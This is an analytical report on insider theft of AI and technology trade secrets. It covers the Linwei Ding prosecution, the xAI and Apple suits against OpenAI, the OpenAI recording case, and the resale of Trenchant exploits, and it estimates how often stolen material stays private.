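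Ding's behaviour fits only half of the argument that thieves keep secrets because they have a business to protect. He kept the documents to himself, which preserved his value as the man who understood them. But he needed investors to know where his expertise came from, and advertising it publicly led to his exposure. He seems to have seen the danger. When a colleague admired their pitch, he replied that he wouldn't dare go back to the United States for some time.

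### What Zhisuan built

Zhisuan is not known to have built anything that worked. It proposed to make a cluster management system, the software that assigns jobs to the chips in a data centre. It had two full-time employees and a part-time employee who helped with finances and marketing. MiraclePlus took a 7% stake in the company in November 2023, for which it normally paid $300,000.

The company had more success finding possible partners. Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, offered to invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus's founder also took part. A university in Sichuan signed a cooperation agreement, and by the conference Ding could list nine partners and prospective customers. Five weeks after the conference he lost access to Google's network, and a week after that he lost his passport.

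Experts for the two sides disagreed about how useful the documents could have been to Ding. Government witnesses testified that the documents would let a reader "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could reproduce the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

Both could be right, because the value of the files depended heavily on who had them. A large chip company could have compared Google's choices with its own and avoided some dead ends. Zhisuan had no chip designers to do this, and the TPU documents described hardware that it could not buy. The GPU documents were probably more useful to it, since Ding and Yuan had hoped to use Nvidia chips. Before Ding took the Rongshu job, another Chinese company had rejected him because Google's systems were largely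 self-developed and people who knew them might not adapt well elsewhere, an objection that would also apply to the documents.

### The defence's account

Ding's lawyers said he was an engineer taking notes to remember his work. They said he had kept notes on everything, including a self-help book, since his first day at Google. Ding told FBI agents much the same during the search, but the jury didn't hear that interview. Chhabria excluded it because the agents had not read Ding his rights and he could reasonably have believed he wasn't free to leave.

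Ding's lawyers also argued that the documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in Google's patents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyer Lora Krsulich mentioned a cartoon that Google had labelled "Confidential". She compared each document to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the other pieces, on which Google had spent billions of dollars.

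The point about access is the most serious of these. The indictment said access to the seven categories was restricted to employees who needed it for their work, which is hard to reconcile with 160,000 readers. But reasonable measures need not be perfect, and all those readers had signed confidentiality agreements. The explanation about personal notes is weaker because it accounts for Ding's use of the Notes app, but not for his downloading the files after promising that he had deleted them.

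The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. In June, Judge Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

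### Why the espionage convictions fell

Economic espionage also requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In 2025, long before the trial, Chhabria let the charges go ahead because the law does not require a government to have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. But he also said the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China, as opposed to himself, "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

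After the verdict, the argument turned on dates.

| Period | What Ding did with the files | His dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded the trade secrets to his cloud account | Joined Rongshu and pitched to private investors |
| September to November 2023 | Nothing that prosecutors charged | Sought work with state-controlled organisations |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer | Applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai |

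At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria told prosecutors that the theft was complete once Ding had uploaded the files. The government therefore had to show that Ding had the intention by April 2023, but the evidence of it came from that autumn. Chhabria found it "very hard" to work backward from that evidence to Ding's intention in April. Casey Boome, for the government, replied that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state organisations as early as May 2022.

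Prosecutors tried to get around the problem by arguing that the upload and the December download were parts of one continuing crime. By the time of the download, Ding was telling Shanghai officials that he would help China match the best computing infrastructure in the world. Chhabria answered that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial, but that might not have been enough, because the indictment dates every count to between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, before the download.

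On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria ruled there was too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) concludes that a defendant's ineptitude, like bad timing, can undermine proof of intent.

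The ruling concerns Ding's state of mind when he uploaded the files. It does not settle whether he would have shared the technology with the state if Zhisuan had succeeded, and his application to the talent programme suggests he would have. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors can appeal the acquittal because it came after a jury had convicted him. They have appealed, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his theft convictions.

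### Jin and Zheng

The Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin was also convicted of theft and acquitted of espionage, but customs agents stopped her documents at the airport. Ding's files were in a cloud account he could open from anywhere, and he had already spent five months in China after the first uploads, so stopping him the day before a flight did much less to contain the files.

Xiaoqing Zheng, the General Electric engineer whose conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage was upheld on appeal, had emailed files to China, while Ding is not known to have sent his to anyone. The charge probably mattered too. A conspiracy can last for years, so prosecutors have more chances to find evidence of intent from the same period than they do with an upload. They did not charge Ding with conspiracy. So far, none of the three cases has produced a lasting conviction for economic espionage itself,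 as opposed to conspiracy to commit it.

### The sentence and Google's loss

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today gives the fine as $25,000, and only the written judgment can settle which figure is right.

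Much of the argument over the sentence concerned financial loss, because federal sentencing guidelines tie the recommended term to the loss a thief caused or intended. Ding's lawyers said that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he had meant to cause it a financial loss. They therefore calculated a range of zero to six months, and asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They relied on Chhabria's view that Ding had seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground.

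Chhabria evidently didn't accept all of this, since he imposed a longer term and ordered restitution. But that $190,000 is far less than the cost of ten years' work on AI data centres, and looks more like the cost of responding to the theft than the value of what Ding took. The prison term was also much shorter than Jin's four years.

### Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The restrictions probably matter much more to MiraclePlus, which invests in many Chinese start-ups, than to Zhisuan.

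The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It had first used the Act in February 2026 against the Russian national Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The Act covers foreign companies that knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the acquittal on the espionage counts did not prevent the department from acting.

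The State Department said that Zhisuan had taken part in or benefited from such a theft on or after 5 January 2023. The claim that it took part is easier to defend, because Ding was planning the company during the later uploads and running it when he downloaded the files. But Chhabria found that he never built a product from them, so any benefit to Zhisuan probably came from what he told investors about Google.

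The case against MiraclePlus is weaker. The department said MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a share of the company, but no evidence at the trial showed that MiraclePlus received the files. Prosecutors portrayed it as one of the organisations Ding deceived.

China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It said the country's progress in AI came from its own research and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. Ding's case can't prove or disprove such a broad claim, but nobody has shown that his files contributed to any Chinese AI system.

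## Where did the material go in other AI and chip cases?

In the newest AI and chip cases, claims about where the material went are still mostly allegations. Two companies have accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through their former employees, and a judge has dismissed one of those lawsuits. US prosecutors have brought charges over secret recordings at OpenAI. They have also brought charges over secrets of Google and a second company, and allege that the defendants opened some of them in Iran. The public evidence is much stronger on how people took the material than on whether any recipient used it. None of the material is known to have been published.

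| Case | Material | Alleged or possible destination | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Secrets about the Grok chatbot | OpenAI | Civil claim, filed August 2025 |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Source code and other confidential information | OpenAI | Dismissed for good, June 2026 |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Hardware secrets | OpenAI's planned consumer devices | Civil claim, filed July 2026 |
| Alfozan | Recordings of meetings at OpenAI | Not established | Charged with interception; trial due January 2027 |
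| Ghandali, Ghandali and Khosravi | Processor secrets from Google, and secrets of a second company | Personal devices, at least one of them used in Iran | Charged February 2026 |

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Li had quit three days after selling about $7 million of his shares. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide the theft.

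xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of misappropriation, fraud, breaking his confidentiality agreement and violating a California law on access to computer data. If the written admission says what xAI claims, it is strong evidence that Li took the material. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because a person can take files for a new job and never hand them over.

The share sale fits the argument that people keep secrets when they have a stake in them. An engineer with $7 million in xAI shares would lose money if a rival caught up. After selling them, he would lose nothing, and a job at the rival would give him a reason to keep the secrets from everyone else. (He might also have sold the shares simply because he was leaving.)

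In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI too, alleging that it had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" meant to obtain xAI's confidential information. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), xAI alleged that OpenAI had targeted Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they had access to its source code, and had offered them large sums to steal it.

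Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight people who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims but didn't get the extra time.

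xAI's second attempt, in March, relied on how OpenAI had recruited Li. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* explains that OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects and worked out where he would fit best, which Lin considered "routine". If that were enough, almost any employer could be sued for interviewing a competitor's engineer. On 15 June she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

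Lin's reasoning seems right given what xAI presented. Motorola had much better evidence against Hytera, including Hytera's own emails. But Lin was deciding whether xAI had alleged enough to continue, and she didn't settle what Li took or whether any of it reached OpenAI. The suit ended before a trial, so xAI can't use it to have experts compare its code with OpenAI's file by file, as Motorola's experts did in its case against Hytera.

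The ruling also does not decide xAI's separate claims against Li. The public evidence does not show what happened to the material he allegedly took.

### Apple's hardware secrets

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, while the two companies were still partners in putting ChatGPT into Apple's products. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) describes a complaint against OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. The former employees are Tang Yew Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer. Apple alleges that they used stolen secrets to speed up work on OpenAI's planned consumer devices.

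The accusations include stealing laptops and using recruitment as espionage (Forlini, 2026, *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*). Apple did not sue Jony Ive, its former design chief, who is working on OpenAI's device.

By September Apple was alleging that 11 former employees had shared its secrets with OpenAI, all of them connected with hardware. Gear Live (2026) reports that Apple also said Liu had referred to tools with the same names as Apple's internal engineering software. This is useful but modest evidence, because engineers remember the names of their old tools and might reuse one without having a copy of the program.

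Apple sued over devices that OpenAI was still planning, so unlike AMSC and Motorola, it had no finished competing product to examine. Any early evidence of use has to come from OpenAI's computers and messages or from the former employees. Apple therefore asked for expedited discovery, which gives faster access to the other side's evidence, so that it could examine the rest of Liu's devices. Judge Edward Davila scheduled a 1 October hearing on the request.

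xAI's defeat suggests that a list of departing employees, even a long one, won't be enough for Apple. But Apple is suing an OpenAI executive personally. If it can prove that Tan knowingly used its secrets, it will have a much easier time showing what OpenAI knew than xAI did with Li, a recruit from outside.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

OpenAI has also accused an employee of spying on it, or at least of recording its executives. On about 30 September 2026, employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The recorder was hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days.

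Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several dates, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Although Alfozan was an employee, he was not an insider to those conversations, because he had no authority to enter the room or attend the meetings.

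FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. The charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Because the charge isn't theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, prosecutors don't have to prove that he recorded a trade secret or meant to give one to anyone.

Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, says that dozens of these recorded meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". A recorder installed around 28 September can't have made the earlier recordings. If both dates are right, there was another recorder, or the same one had been used before. The Justice Department's name for the one OpenAI found, "Recording Device 1", also suggests that there was more than one.

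Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of photographing confidential files and uploading files to Dropbox, an online storage service. The uploads could matter more than the recorder because Dropbox users can share files by sending a link.

He allegedly used a chatbot to prepare, through his wife's account. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the questions covered how to build a continuous recorder, encrypt its memory card and listen live through a browser. Live listening would have let another person hear a meeting without receiving a file, but the questions are not evidence that the finished device had this feature.

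### Who were the recordings for?

Prosecutors have not settled on a motive. In an October court filing, they wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

There is some evidence for each. On the business side, Alfozan was a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, and a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. On the government side, prosecutors say he had been in frequent contact with Saudi officials and planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on 12 October, on one-way tickets that the Saudi government had booked. After his arrest, the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail.

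The bail offer could be consular help for a citizen in trouble, though it was unusually generous. The tickets are harder to explain as consular help because he had planned the trip before his arrest. They are equally consistent with a government recruiting an AI engineer and with one collecting recordings from a spy, and those motives are hard to separate in a country where the royal family runs the state. None of this evidence shows that anyone in Saudi Arabia received a recording.

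American officials have described the case in stronger terms than the charge supports. The complaint does not allege spying, but when the Justice Department announced the arrest, the director of national intelligence mentioned "foreign threats" and the FBI's director called protecting such technology a counterintelligence priority.

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, partly because the consulate's offer looked to him like a blank cheque. Alfozan's lawyer then argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three old friends. Tse remarked that, at least for the moment, the court was dealing with "no spy story", according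 to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

Tse was deciding on bail, not guilt, and his remark covers only what prosecutors had given him by then. The next day they asked for Alfozan to be sent back to jail, and a hearing was scheduled for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

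For now, the recordings belong in the "unknown" category. Investigators have the copies on his computer. If the Dropbox records and his messages show that he never shared the recordings, the case will look much like Ding's.

### Google's phone processors and the trip to Iran

In February 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against three Iranian nationals over secrets that included the design of Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Samaneh Ghandali had worked at Google as a hardware engineer and her sister Soroor as an intern before both moved to another technology company. Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, had applied to Google several times without success. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports 14 counts of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and destruction of evidence.

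The couple allegedly kept Google's secrets on their personal devices and went on opening them. They also spent months photographing hundreds of computer screens that displayed confidential information from Google and from a second firm, which the Department of Justice calls Company 2. Photography is slow, but it avoids the kind of monitoring that companies rely on most. A security system can record that an employee opened a document, which is part of the job. It has no way of recording that someone then pointed a phone at the screen. (Ding's copying and pasting got past Google's software for a similar reason.)

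There is evidence that Company 2's secrets were accessible in Iran, but not that Google's processor designs were, although the couple allegedly had those on personal devices as well. On the night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of Company 2 material on her husband's work screen. While they were there, those photographs were opened on one of her devices, and he opened other Company 2 files.

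The trip to Iran is also not evidence that anyone there received anything. People take their phones on family visits, and an engineer might look at work files on a trip for ordinary reasons. The photographs from the night before are more suspicious, because someone who wanted to keep up with work would not normally need pictures of a spouse's screen. But prosecutors charged theft and conspiracy, not economic espionage. An espionage charge would probably face the same problem as the one against Ding, because travel to a country is weak evidence of what a person intended when they took the files.

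The material therefore reached personal devices, if the charges are right, and its fate after that is unknown.

### Were model weights among the material?

The reported accusations in these cases concern source code, conversations, and hardware and processor designs. None involves an insider copying the weights of a finished model for private use. Four disputes are far too few to conclude that no insider has done it.

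Trade secret law would allow an owner to sue over stolen weights. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says that the weights of leading models and the private methods developers use to train them undoubtedly qualify as trade secrets.

The firm finds distillation a harder question. In distillation, a competitor sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can do this through the model's public service, without an insider or a copy of the weights. Answers that a company sells to the public may not qualify as trade secrets at all. Distillation also makes thefts of weights harder to recognise from outside, because a rival model that behaves suspiciously like the original may have learned from its answers instead of being built from a stolen copy.

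## How does stolen material escape from private hands?

Resale is the best-documented way for stolen material to leave its first recipient. Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker, and a South Korean broker later had some of the code. In 2026 researchers described an iPhone attack kit that three groups had used. Two former employees have linked it to Williams's division, but nobody has shown that he sold it. Most other routes are possible but undocumented. In the best-known cases where a company's code became public, the leak seems to have started with an employee, not a rival that had been using the code.

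### The routes

| Route | Closest example | Documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | A South Korean broker used code that Williams had sold to a Russian one | Yes |
| Analysis of products | AMSC copied its altered software from a Sinovel turbine | Yes, for compiled software |
| Break-in at the recipient | The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost a hacking tool it had developed itself | Only for an original owner |
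| Staff who move again | Engineers took Motorola's files to Hytera, but none is known to have taken them on to a third firm | Possible |
| Failed or acquired company | Uber bought Otto and later handed its self-driving unit to Aurora | Possible |
| Court disclosure | Judges handled Waymo's and Motorola's secrets but kept the technical details out of public files | Possible |

A company that recruits a rival's engineers for the files they bring has hired people who are willing to take files from an employer. They might do the same to the company, and the public might never hear of it, because the company could hardly ask the police to recover material it had stolen.

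When one company buys another, it gets the computers, any stolen files on them, and usually the staff. Uber took that risk when it bought Otto, though there is no sign that anything of Waymo's later went to Aurora with Uber's self-driving unit. Bankruptcy seems more dangerous because the liquidator may sell servers without knowing what is on them, and former employees with copies at home no longer have a business to protect.

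The NSA's loss of its EternalBlue hacking tool suggests how much damage a break-in at a recipient of stolen secrets could do. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that someone stole and exposed the tool in 2017. North Korea then used it in the WannaCry attack, and hackers linked to Russia used it in NotPetya. A start-up presumably guards stolen documents less well than an intelligence agency guards its tools.

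Customers who take a product apart, as Sinovel's could, normally get only the compiled program. Hacking tools are more exposed because every attack sends at least part of the tool to the victim's device, where a researcher may find it.

Courts have been careful with sensitive information so far. In Williams's case, for example, L3Harris gave the judge its damage estimates under seal. Government paperwork may be a bigger risk than lawsuits, since Waymo learned about Otto's LiDAR from a public records request.

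### How Peter Williams sold Trenchant's tools

Williams worked for Trenchant, the L3Harris division that makes exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into phones and computers. The most valuable are zero-days, which rely on flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Trenchant sells them only to the US government and a few allies. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant.

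Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), by the journalist Kim Zetter, draws on the statement of facts filed with Williams's guilty plea. In April 2022 Williams set up an email account under the name "John Taylor" and offered an exploit to a Russian company that buys and resells them. He copied tools from Trenchant's isolated network onto a portable hard drive. At home he removed anything that identified him or Trenchant, then sent the tools to the buyer in encrypted form.

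The contracts avoided Arrow's paradox, the problem that a buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it. The broker paid a first instalment once it had confirmed that the code worked, and more if the code kept working. The first contract was worth about $240,000, and the broker promised $2 million in one from December 2023. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

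These terms gave Williams a financial interest in secrecy. If an exploit had become public, the software's maker would have fixed the flaw, and Williams's later payments would probably have stopped. But he had sold the code to a company that resold exploits, so his interest in secrecy didn't stop the code from spreading.

In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. Williams became general manager the same month and oversaw the internal investigation, which found no break-in. Trenchant fired one of his subordinates, who denies stealing anything, and prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the man took the blame. In June 2025, while the FBI was also investigating, Williams signed a $500,000 contract and delivered another tool. He confessed that summer, after agents showed him their evidence.

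Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). He admitted stealing eight components over three years. On 24 February 2026, Judge AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). His prison term is more than seven times as long as Linwei Ding's.

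The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million. Zero Day reports that Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to give up. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, a figure that came from Williams's own guess at what two of the eight tools were worth.

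Prosecutors did not charge him with economic espionage, so they never had to prove that he meant to help a foreign government. His lawyer told the court that they had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to a foreign government. That argument is not very persuasive, because the broker openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. But Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts shows how hard it can be to prove what a thief expected a government to gain.

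### Where his tools went

Court papers don't name the Russian buyer, but at the plea hearing a prosecutor described a September 2023 price announcement that matches one by Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker. On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk.

There is evidence that the tools travelled further. Williams told the FBI that he had recognised code he wrote and sold to the Russian buyer when a South Korean broker was using it, and that he still sold the Russians at least one more tool. His account is probably true, because he knew the code well and the admission made him look worse, but it doesn't establish how the South Koreans got the code. Zetter inferred that the Russian buyer had passed it on. That is the most natural explanation, although the code could also have come from another leak at Trenchant.

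The Treasury said more directly that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The Treasury may well have relied on intelligence that it can't publish, but no court has tested the statement. It is also unclear from the statement whether the unauthorised user was the South Korean broker or someone else.

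Together, the admission and the Treasury's statement are enough to classify the case as "passed on privately", and they make it the clearest onward transfer among the cases covered so far. The eight tools are not known to have been published. When Williams pleaded guilty, the US attorney said foreign hackers had "likely used" them against many victims, but did not identify any.

### The iPhone attack kit

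A week after the sentence, Google and the security firm iVerify described Coruna, a kit for breaking into older iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users in less than a year:

- In February 2025, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians who visited compromised websites.
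- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

iVerify put the number of affected devices at 42,000 or more, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). Google considered it unclear how the kit had spread, but thought its travels pointed to a market in second-hand exploits.

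Blaming Williams for this requires showing that the kit was American, that Trenchant made it, and that Williams sold it. The evidence for each claim is weaker than for the one before it.

An American origin is quite likely. iVerify's co-founder, Rocky Cole, noticed that the programmers were native English speakers whose comments resembled the inside jokes of American defence contractors. Nextgov reported that he called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet".

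Code analysis offers some indirect support. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, concluded that Coruna was an updated version of tools from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had targeted its own employees. The company was more cautious at first, because two programmers can exploit the same flaw independently, but it changed its view after examining the programs. It does not name a developer. Russia has accused the NSA of running Triangulation, and the NSA has declined to comment.

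The evidence linking Trenchant to the kit comes mainly from two former employees, who told TechCrunch that the division had probably designed it. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) cites the security researcher Costin Raiu, who pointed out that several of the exploits are named after birds and that Trenchant uses bird names internally. The former employees are in a good position to know, but they are anonymous, and neither Trenchant nor the US government has confirmed their account. The bird names are weak evidence on their own, especially since many other parts of the kit have nothing to do with birds.

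There is no direct evidence that Williams sold Coruna. TechCrunch raised the possibility that Operation Zero had bought the kit and resold it, and the timing fits, because Coruna's developers were still updating it in late 2023, when Williams was selling tools. The quantities fit less well, because he admitted to eight components and Coruna contains 23 exploits plus the software that holds them together. One component could include several exploits, but the court papers don't describe any of the eight. If the kit was Trenchant's, someone else could have leaked it, perhaps at one of the governments that had it.

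Whoever leaked it, Coruna was close to public by the end of 2025. The fake websites sent it to vulnerable iPhones anywhere in the world, and Google collected all five of its attack methods. A capable criminal could have done the same and obtained the working programs, though not necessarily the developers' original files. By then Apple had fixed the flaws, so the kit worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them.

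### Employees who apparently published code

In January 2023 someone posted about 45 gigabytes of source code from Yandex, Russia's largest search company, on a hacking forum, where anyone could download it. The code covered most of Yandex's main services, including search, maps and taxis. Specialists in search rankings soon extracted a list of more than 1,900 factors the company had used to order its results.

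Yandex denied that hackers had broken in. Grigory Bakunov, a former executive, told the news site BleepingComputer that an employee had leaked the code for political reasons and had not tried to sell it to competitors. The files were dated 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The date fits Bakunov's account, although whoever posted the files could have chosen it. The leaker's name is not publicly known.

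Two months later GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed parts of Twitter's source code at the company's request. A user called "FreeSpeechEnthusiast" had posted them. The *New York Times* reported that the code had apparently been public for several months, and that Twitter's executives suspected someone who had left the company in 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and dismissed much of the staff. Twitter obtained a subpoena ordering GitHub to identify the user, but no name is known to have become public.

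The username looks like a joke about Musk, who calls himself a free speech absolutist. A grudge is the obvious motive, but that is a guess based on a username and a date. In both cases the apparent motive is non-commercial, the kind that makes publication attractive to someone with nothing to sell.

Apple's iBoot code, which starts up an iPhone, became public more slowly. The news site Motherboard reported that a junior Apple employee took it in 2016 and gave it to a group of five friends who studied ways round the iPhone's restrictions. Members of the group said they had never meant it to go further, but one of them shared it, the others lost track of the copies, and in February 2018 someone posted the code on GitHub. The employee didn't publish the code, but sharing it with a few friends who had no commercial reason to keep it secret was enough for it to leak.

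### The arithmetic of several holders

More holders mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each holder has a probability p of letting the material become public in a given year, and that every holder and every year is independent of the others. With n holders over t years, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

If p, the yearly chance that the material escapes from any one holder, is 5%, the chance that it escapes from at least one of three holders within three years is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. The 5% is invented, not estimated from the cases. The table uses it as the starting point and varies the other assumptions.

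| Situation over three years | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| One holder | 14% |
| Three independent holders | 37% |
| Three holders that always leak together | 14% |
| One holder in the first year, two in the second, four in the third | 30% |
| Three independent holders, one of them with a 30% yearly chance | 75% |

Leaks are most obviously not independent when holders share a weakness. If all three holders use the same storage company, one break-in exposes every copy. Because shared weaknesses make leaks come in clusters, they bring the chance of at least one leak down towards the figure for a single holder, though one leak is still enough to ruin the owner.

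Resale has the opposite effect, because each holder can create more holders. An owner who knows of one thief may be dealing with four by the third year, as in the table, and would have no way to count them. Each firm also has less reason to keep the secret as more firms share it, because it earns less from the secret and so has less to lose if it becomes public.

Later holders may also be more careless than the first. Coruna's earliest known user chose its targets, while the criminals who had it ten months later attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited their websites. In the last row of the table, two careful holders would have a 26% combined chance of a leak, and adding one careless holder almost triples that chance.

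## How often do insider thefts stay private?

Most insider thefts probably stay private, because the insiders in the research were usually moving to a new job or starting a business and gained nothing by publishing. Nobody knows the exact share, and none of the main studies that count cases reports how often the material became public. Prosecutions probably overstate how common private use is, since the law favours cases in which someone meant to profit. News reports of leaks understate it, because public leaks are hard to miss while private use can go unnoticed for years.

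### The cases side by side

"Unknown" marks a point that the court papers and news reports leave open, and "alleged" marks a claim that nobody has yet proved or admitted in court.

| Case | Material | Recipient | Evidence of use | Fate | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin | Motorola phone-system documents | None | None | Recovered | Customs search at an airport |
| Zheng | General Electric turbine files | His nephew in China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
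| Wabtec | Faiveley's brake drawings | Wabtec, a former licensee | Judges found misappropriation likely | Used by one recipient | Unknown |
| RC4 | Cipher source code | The public | Hundreds of unlicensed products | Published | The posting |
| Sinovel | AMSC turbine code | Sinovel | Altered software in working turbines | Used by one recipient | Technicians checking a faulty turbine |
| Hytera | Motorola radio code and documents | Hytera | Matching errors in the code, internal emails | Used by one recipient | Unknown |
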